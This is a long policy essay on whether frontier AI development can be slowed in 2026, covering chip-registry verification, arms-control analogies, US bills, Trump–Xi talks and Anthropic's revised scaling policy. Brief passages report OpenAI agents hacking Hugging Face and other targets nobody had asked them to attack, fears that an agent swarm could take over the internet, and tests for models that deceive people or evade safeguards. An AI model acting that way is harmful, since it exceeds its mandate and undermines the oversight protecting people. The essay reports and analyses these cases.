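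Anthropic says in the post that if systems existed to check all this, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is more specific than anything Amodei or Hassabis offered at Davos. But the word "expect" leaves Anthropic free to change its mind, and the condition depends on systems that nobody has built. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this as a vague willingness to take part, and points out that Anthropic released new frontier models five days later. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement, since no other developer had agreed to stop.

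Favaro and Clark also distinguished detecting that somebody has broken the rules from verifying that nobody has. They thought even detection, the lower standard, would be much harder for AI than for other technologies.

### How inspectors could check

Most research on verification concerns compute, because chips are physical objects that a government can count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ten methods. Some, such as satellite images and estimates of energy use, need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Others require that country to admit inspectors or accept rules about its hardware.

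A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors could then check a random sample of *n* chips. If a country had secretly moved a fraction *f* of its registered chips, the inspectors would find at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% were missing, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of detecting this. The registry would miss chips that never entered it, including smuggled ones, those sold before it began and any from a hidden factory. It would also not show what the registered chips were doing.

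Inspecting data centres would help with this and would reveal large unregistered sites, whose power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites. From outside, though, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a model. Inspectors could confuse the two even from inside, because chips used for reinforcement learning also spend much of their time running the model, to produce attempts at a task.

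The third method checks the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, and that developers keep records of each run. An inspector could then ask a developer to prove that the declared run had produced those weights, for instance by repeating part of it. This could expose a developer whose training run was larger than declared. It would not catch training on chips outside the system, so the paper also proposed monitoring the chip supply. The method also requires both sides to trust the software on the chips.

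All three methods become less effective as algorithms improve, because a cheat needs fewer chips. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train and assumes that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of six each year. The cheat takes Nvidia H100 chips from a registry of one million and trains on them for 100 days, with each chip doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

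| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips needed | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 620 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 22,000 |

With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 of these chips need roughly 40 megawatts, which is enough to stand out. The 130 chips need less than 200 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

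The table may exaggerate how quickly the problem grows. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the cheat would still need about 4,400 chips after three years. But Patel and Han tested only pretraining, at a far smaller scale than any frontier model. Their result also raises another difficulty for inspectors, because a company can copy a better dataset without moving any chips.

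Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations had already worried some supporters of compute limits. The *AI 2040* plan for a slowdown would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov estimated that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the newest methods. If so, a registry would still be useful for now, but another commenter concluded that hidden projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

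People can sometimes find what chip monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Some are built into chips or attached to them, and others, such as whistleblower programmes, rely on people. A secret project with 130 chips would still need skilled staff who knew about it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Some of them might report a violation, though employees in an authoritarian country would risk much more by doing so. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. A neutral country such as Singapore could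 host trials.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a complex technology. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987, and by 1991 their countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and continuously monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. The two governments had little trust in each other, so distrust between Washington and Beijing does not by itself rule out verification.

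The nuclear comparison holds best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to make, and few factories can produce them. Inspectors can compare what left a factory with what they find in a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Both systems are weakest at undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors regularly checked its declared material.

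The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering a limit on compute to prevent that capability. Limits on plutonium don't have this problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated eight kilograms as enough for somebody to make a bomb. A trained model is also a file, so someone could steal a complete copy without training anything, while the original stayed where inspectors expect to find it.

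Finding 10,000 AI chips isn't suspicious, because ordinary businesses use them too, whereas any undeclared intermediate-range missile was a violation. Fudan University raises military secrecy as another obstacle. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Neither the US nor China is likely to let foreign inspectors see how its military uses computing power, but exempting military data centres would give each side a place to hide a training run.

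### Goldstein's objections and the replies

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein lists five obstacles to what he calls AI arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the article, but the views are his own. The first four, which he takes largely from Anthropic's post, are that there is too little time, that AI is easier to conceal than missiles, that the system would have to cover every developer in the world, and that it would need the cooperation of chip designers and manufacturers. The fifth is China, and he points out that the word never appears in Anthropic's analysis.

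His point about chipmakers also suggests a partial answer to the problem of covering every developer. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, so governments could begin a registry at a few factories instead of searching for thousands of developers. While frontier training still took tens of thousands of chips, a pause would not need to cover all the start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups working on AI, which Fudan University argues it could never do. If the number of chips needed fell as fast as in the table, that objection would become much stronger within a few years.

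IFP recommends preparing before anyone has agreed to slow down. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, while national AI institutes build the technical capacity. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification that would draw on arms control between rivals who had little trust in each other. Preparing early would shorten the delay once governments wanted an agreement, but a UN process could itself take years.

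Anthropic did not name China, but its condition that developers "in multiple countries" take part makes little sense unless China is included, and Fudan University read the post as requiring both China and the United States. Goldstein thinks China's interest in AI safeguards is mainly a way to blunt the American lead. That motive could lead Beijing to sign an agreement, since a slowdown would restrain American companies too. Good verification would matter more than why either side had signed, though a government that signs because it expects to get away with cheating is a harder case.

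Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Chinese inspectors could easily see that American companies had stopped releasing better models, but they would need access to secret data centres to know that the research had stopped.

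## Transformer's argument that governments were in no position to help

Chip registries, inspections and penalties for cheating need governments. During the week of the Davos meeting, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argued that governments were unlikely to provide them.

Hashim argued that both CEOs wanted to slow down but neither would do it alone, so they needed somebody to step in. Only governments working together could do that, he wrote, and only within a functioning international order. But the other big story at Davos was that this order was collapsing. He concluded that coordination looked like "a pipe dream" just when the companies were close to building the technology that made it necessary.

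Hashim wrote that the CEOs were "crying out for help", which is stronger than anything they said on stage. Hassabis wanted international standards. Amodei asked Washington for a chip ban and said that he and Hassabis could then settle things between themselves. On his account, the American companies didn't need a government to slow them down. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training that summer without an agreement, but those pauses lasted weeks. For anything longer, Hashim's argument depends on what governments could do.

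### Carney's speech

Hashim's evidence that the world order was collapsing came from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who spoke at Davos on 20 January, the same day as Hassabis and Amodei. *Principled and pragmatic*, the official text of his speech (Carney, 2026), describes a rupture in that order and "the beginning of a brutal reality" in which nothing constrains the great powers.

According to Carney, countries like Canada had always known that the rules-based order was partly a fiction. The strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them, and others went along because American power helped provide open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. That bargain failed once great powers began to use tariffs, financial systems and supply chains as weapons. Carney compared countries that still invoked the old order to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav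 Havel. Every morning the greengrocer puts up a sign in his window with a communist slogan he doesn't believe, and the system survives because all the other shopkeepers do the same. Carney wanted countries to stop invoking the old order.

Hashim quotes Carney's description of a world "where the most powerful pursue their interests" but leaves out the end of the sentence, which in the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), is "using economic integration as coercion". Carney was talking mostly about trade, finance and territory, and the institutions he named as under threat were the World Trade Organization, the United Nations and the UN climate conferences. None of these had the power to slow AI development, so their decline did not remove an existing means of slowing it, though it did make them less promising places to create one.

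Carney also drew a more hopeful conclusion than Hashim did. His message, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's website, was that middle powers are not powerless. He wanted them to form different coalitions for different problems, and said Canada was already working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud computing companies. But that work was meant to protect Canada's independence, not to slow AI development. Carney also accepted that great powers could manage alone for now, which supports Hashim's argument, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

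### Whether a slowdown needs an international order

A slowdown may not need a working international order, because so few countries have frontier developers. A US law could hold Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI to the same limit, and penalties would remove the advantage of racing that creates a prisoner's dilemma. Congress could also remove the antitrust obstacle to coordination.

The law would not bind Chinese developers, so it could last only as long as the American lead. If China kept its present pace, a three-month lead would allow a 10% slowdown for two and a half years, but a 60% slowdown, the smallest that would match Amodei's question at Davos, for only five months. Congress alone could therefore deliver something like Hassabis's "slightly slower pace", but the years Amodei wished for would require China's cooperation, unless the United States was willing to fall behind.

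Other governments had less power over the American companies. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. If a company can refuse to have its model tested, the institute is in no position to control how fast the company develops AI.

Judging by the Cold War, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not need a healthy international order. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Hashim wrote that any agreement based on trust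 in the United States looked out of reach. He may have been right, but SALT I did not depend much on trust, because each side could count the other's launchers with its own satellites.

The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Governments can count missile silos from satellite images, but those images don't show what a data centre is computing. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. AI developers could similarly respond to a limit on compute by improving their algorithms. The SALT I talks also took two and a half years, longer than the one to two years in which Amodei thought AGI might arrive. An agreement also lasts only while both governments want it. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

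### What the White House did

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

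A single department kept a leading company's best models off the market for almost three weeks without a treaty or a new law, which is the best evidence against the idea that governments were in no position to act. However, the department controlled the models' release, not their development.

In September, after Amodei published his essay on pacing, politicians from both parties noticed that the companies were asking for rules. TechRadar quoted US Vice President J.D. Vance in its headline, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

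But a company can ask for regulation without asking to be slowed down. TechRadar pointed out that nobody had named a future model that would be delayed. A company that asks for regulation also may not want it to be strict. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

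Campaigners for stricter rules were also asking mainly for oversight. A letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory government safety standards and independent evaluations of advanced models. Its signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, ARI's president, Carson (2026), asked for mandatory incident reporting and guaranteed access for auditors. He noted that when outside evaluators investigated the hacking by OpenAI's models that summer, OpenAI decided what they could examine and when. Rules like these could delay companies that failed to meet them but wouldn't limit how fast compliant companies could go.

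On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

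The accord was not an agreement to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building data centres rapidly despite local opposition, which would give the companies more compute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

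In early December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that they had to form internal safety teams by the same date, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The accord did not limit the speed of AI development, though auditors with enough access could one day check whether a company was complying with such a limit.

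### The bills in Congress

By the autumn, Congress had produced many proposals but had passed no law on frontier AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Two of that summer's bills show how limited the early proposals were. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman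 Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). That ability would not prevent a company from building a more capable system.

By 4 December there were three stronger proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

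| Proposal | Main oversight powers | Direct limits on pace |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Evaluations by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | No |
| **MONITOR Act** | Government approval before any advanced model's release | No |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and tests before internal use as well as release | Yes |

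The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, which could presumably include compute. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would directly address the process Amodei called the thing to watch. The draft would slow development only if CAISI decided to use the power and chose a limit.

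The MONITOR Act could slow development indirectly. If a company has to wait for approval before selling a model, it earns revenue from that model later and may have less to spend on the next one. The SAFE AI Act goes further because it also covers a company's own use of unreleased models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the draft became law in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after the end of Amodei's Davos forecast of one to two years. They could still arrive in time under Hassabis's longer forecast.

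The draft also had only one Republican backer. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In November he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

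### The Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in a year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and agreed to discuss AI. This suggests that the breakdown of international order had not made cooperation between the great powers impossible.

Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the first day of the Washington talks, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's remarks that day suggest China's position was different. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But urging safeguards is not the same as urging a slowdown, and Xi had recently told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that China would develop a shared cloud platform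 for training AI models, according to White.

The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who said the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty limiting AI development would need both sides to agree on what it limits.

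*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the incident channel to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and the first limits on long-range missiles came nine years later. A channel for incidents could help the two countries handle an AI system that had escaped control, but it would not require either to slow AI development.

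In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI needed at least "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance. Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes beyond a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to make it more capable.

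George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the two sides might prefer to begin with subjects easier than AI and chip controls, such as farm trade, which could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Small steps make sense if the countries are in an assurance game. But the United States had tightened limits on chip sales to China three days before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said this would test the improvement in relations. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

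### How far the prediction has held

As of 5 December 2026, no American law or agreement with China required anyone to develop AI more slowly. Hashim was right to expect that the CEOs would not get such help that year.

His explanation has held up less well. The US government was able to negotiate with China and, in June, to act against a leading company. It chose to concentrate on safety oversight and expand data centres, under a president who opposed limits on the technology. Xi was more willing to talk about safeguards but did not propose a slower pace either. Both governments could have done more, so their unwillingness explains the result better than the collapse of international institutions does.

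The January article also paid too little attention to what one country could do alone. In the same newsletter, Transformer reported that Obernolte might introduce a federal AI bill within weeks, and that a House committee had advanced a bill to give Congress oversight of chip exports. By October, Hashim himself thought the opportunity for AI policy "feels wide open", and in December he called the new bills "an immensely positive sign".

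Governments can become willing to help faster than a world order can change, for instance after an election or a serious accident. Hashim and colleagues report a poll for Transformer in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, a year after the end of Amodei's range but two years before the start of Hassabis's.

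## How later words and conduct compare with the Davos statements

Hashim's argument assumed that both CEOs wanted help slowing down. Governments set no limit on the pace of development in 2026, so it is unknown how the two men would have responded to one. But their later writing, campaigning and management of their companies give some idea of how much they meant what they said at Davos.

### What would count as evidence

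The Davos transcripts are good evidence that Hassabis and Amodei wish AI would arrive later, but a CEO can honestly wish that and still be unwilling to give anything up for it. What each man did when acting on that wish required a sacrifice helps show whether he was willing to make one.

The best evidence that Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said at Davos is action that hurts their own companies, such as holding back a model that customers would pay for. A binding commitment is also strong evidence, because it could hurt the company later. Consistency across audiences is weaker evidence, though a CEO who warned the public while reassuring investors would seem less sincere.

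A made-up example shows why giving up profit can be stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. Suppose you think a CEO is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere CEOs and 60% of insincere ones would sign a popular open letter, a signature raises the chance that the CEO is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If half of sincere CEOs but only 5% of insincere ones would delay a profitable model to slow the pace, a delay raises that chance to 91%.

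Lobbying is especially revealing because domestic competition can't explain why a company would ask for weak laws. A law that binds every American developer puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, so a CEO who feels unable to slow down alone because of competitors at home should want strict rules for all of them.

### Amodei's January essay

Six days after the Davos session, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, because the recipe is so simple. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

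He did see a way to "a slight moderation". Democracies could withhold chips and use the time they gained to build AI more carefully, while still winning comfortably. Laws and industry standards would manage the race between companies within those democracies.

Amodei's essay repeats the argument he made on stage at Davos but proposes a smaller slowdown. At Davos he had asked about slowing to Hassabis's timeline, a cut of 60% to 90%. The essay is more realistic about American competition. On stage he had expected to work things out with Hassabis, but in the essay he wanted a legal framework.

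Amodei wanted to start with mild laws that require transparency, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers disclose how they manage serious risks. He feared that stricter rules would lead to time wasted on useless tests and provoke a backlash. He wrote that the rules should become proportionately stronger if strong evidence of danger emerged.

Hashim thought this far too timid. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he pointed out that Amodei expected powerful AI in perhaps one or two years, while SB 53 had passed nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. If a light transparency law took that long, binding rules that waited for its results would probably come too late. Hashim also thought Anthropic's conduct didn't fit the warnings. Amodei worried about undemocratic countries with large data centres but let them invest in his company.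 He wanted AI companies to have strong governance but was reportedly planning a stock market listing that would make Anthropic's weaker. Hashim added that the company had weakened bills before.

The point about timing is hard to answer because it relies on Amodei's own forecast. Amodei could say that American policymakers had rejected even his modest proposals, as he complained in the essay. But that shows only that stronger ones would have been hard to pass, not that they were unnecessary. Hashim noticed that Amodei kept switching between calling transparency wise and calling it all that politics would allow.

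By June, Amodei had changed his position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. He wanted mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

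Amodei cited new evidence as his reason, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That fits his January remarks about letting rules follow evidence. He also now worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology, which supports Hashim. His own proposal still dealt mainly with releasing models, and a company could have complied while developing new ones as fast as before.

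### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February, five weeks after Davos, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had followed since 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. Several news outlets reported that the company had dropped a promise to stop training if safety fell behind.

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the 2024 version maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also says the old policy included a commitment to pause.

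In the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses the lead |
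| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor is close behind and can't make that case | No |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and describes the situation that most people who worry about a race have in mind. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it had been before it made any promises.

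In effect, Anthropic first promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, then replaced that promise with one to hold back if they did too, a change that makes sense in an assurance game.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no single company could probably provide some of the safeguards that future models might need, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers.

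Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The article also reports that Amodei and the board unanimously approved Anthropic's new policy. Semafor linked the decision to recent remarks by Amodei and Hassabis about the difficulty of slowing down alone.

The change makes Anthropic's policy consistent with what Amodei said at Davos. Until February, he told audiences that his company couldn't slow down by itself, even though its own rules required it to do so in some circumstances. However, he resolved the contradiction by removing that requirement before it had held the company back much. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced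 the safeguards for its current models at what it called reasonable cost.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. The company instead promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. These measures make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't require it to stop.

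Anthropic wrote the policy and had already revised it three times, so the old pledge was never fully binding. The company could still pause after withdrawing the pledge, and it partly halted its training that summer.

### The July letter

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

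The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people with quite different views could sign it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when a slower pace would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He wanted it to mention an option to stop.

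The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release and later more than 1,300. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, these signatories made up 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their respective workforces. Senior people signed at higher rates than these averages.

Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz names two senior signatories from Google DeepMind, its chief strategy officer and its vice-president for AI safety, but he doesn't name Hassabis or mention an endorsement from the company. Mowshowitz is unlikely to have left out the company's chief executive, so Hassabis had probably not signed by then. Hassabis may still have agreed with the letter, since two weeks earlier he had published a proposal that went further in one respect.

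Amodei's signature is weak evidence that he was willing to make sacrifices, because the signatories asked for action from the US government, not from Anthropic. It is better evidence of consistency, because he was now asking for the means to make the kind of agreement that, at Davos, he had called very hard to enforce. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said the letter almost seemed like "a call for help". Hashim had said much the same about the two CEOs in January. That was an exaggeration then, but by July it fairly described what more than a thousand employees in their industry were doing.

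### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in mid-July, called for an American body to test the most capable models. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

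The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer shared it openly. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

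Hassabis added that the system could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the closest he came to saying how the industry might reach the slower pace he had wished for at Davos. Such a body might also avoid the antitrust problem, because federal supervision could make a joint slowdown legal.

But he didn't explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need or how they would make a company comply. Like other rules about releases, the tests wouldn't cover a company's own use of new models. He also made no promise about what Google DeepMind would do before such a body existed.

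His message was consistent. At Davos he called the technical side of safety tractable "if we have the time and space". In July he wrote that people could deal with the risks only if they gave themselves "the time and space", and that they weren't doing so. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he told an audience there in June that he worried about a race to the bottom among the top companies and wanted "smart regulation" that could keep up.

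Hassabis also lobbied for the plan. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had been talking to the Trump administration, said the heads of the other main companies broadly agreed, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the plan was growing.

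In September, Hassabis was among the CEOs who publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Parekh's newsletter. This endorses a slower pace more clearly than anything he had said on stage in January, though public support requires little of him. Other commentators gave it little attention, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) mentions favourable responses only from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

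### What Amodei committed Anthropic to

Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Hassabis backed, was much more direct than the one from January. Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, along with other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

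He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, so extra time was more valuable. That reasonably explains a change of mind since 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for a change since January, when he already thought powerful AI might be a year or two away.

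He now hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, a substantial change since January. If those levels were one to two years away at full speed, gaining that time would mean cutting the average pace by a third to two-thirds, far more than a slight moderation.

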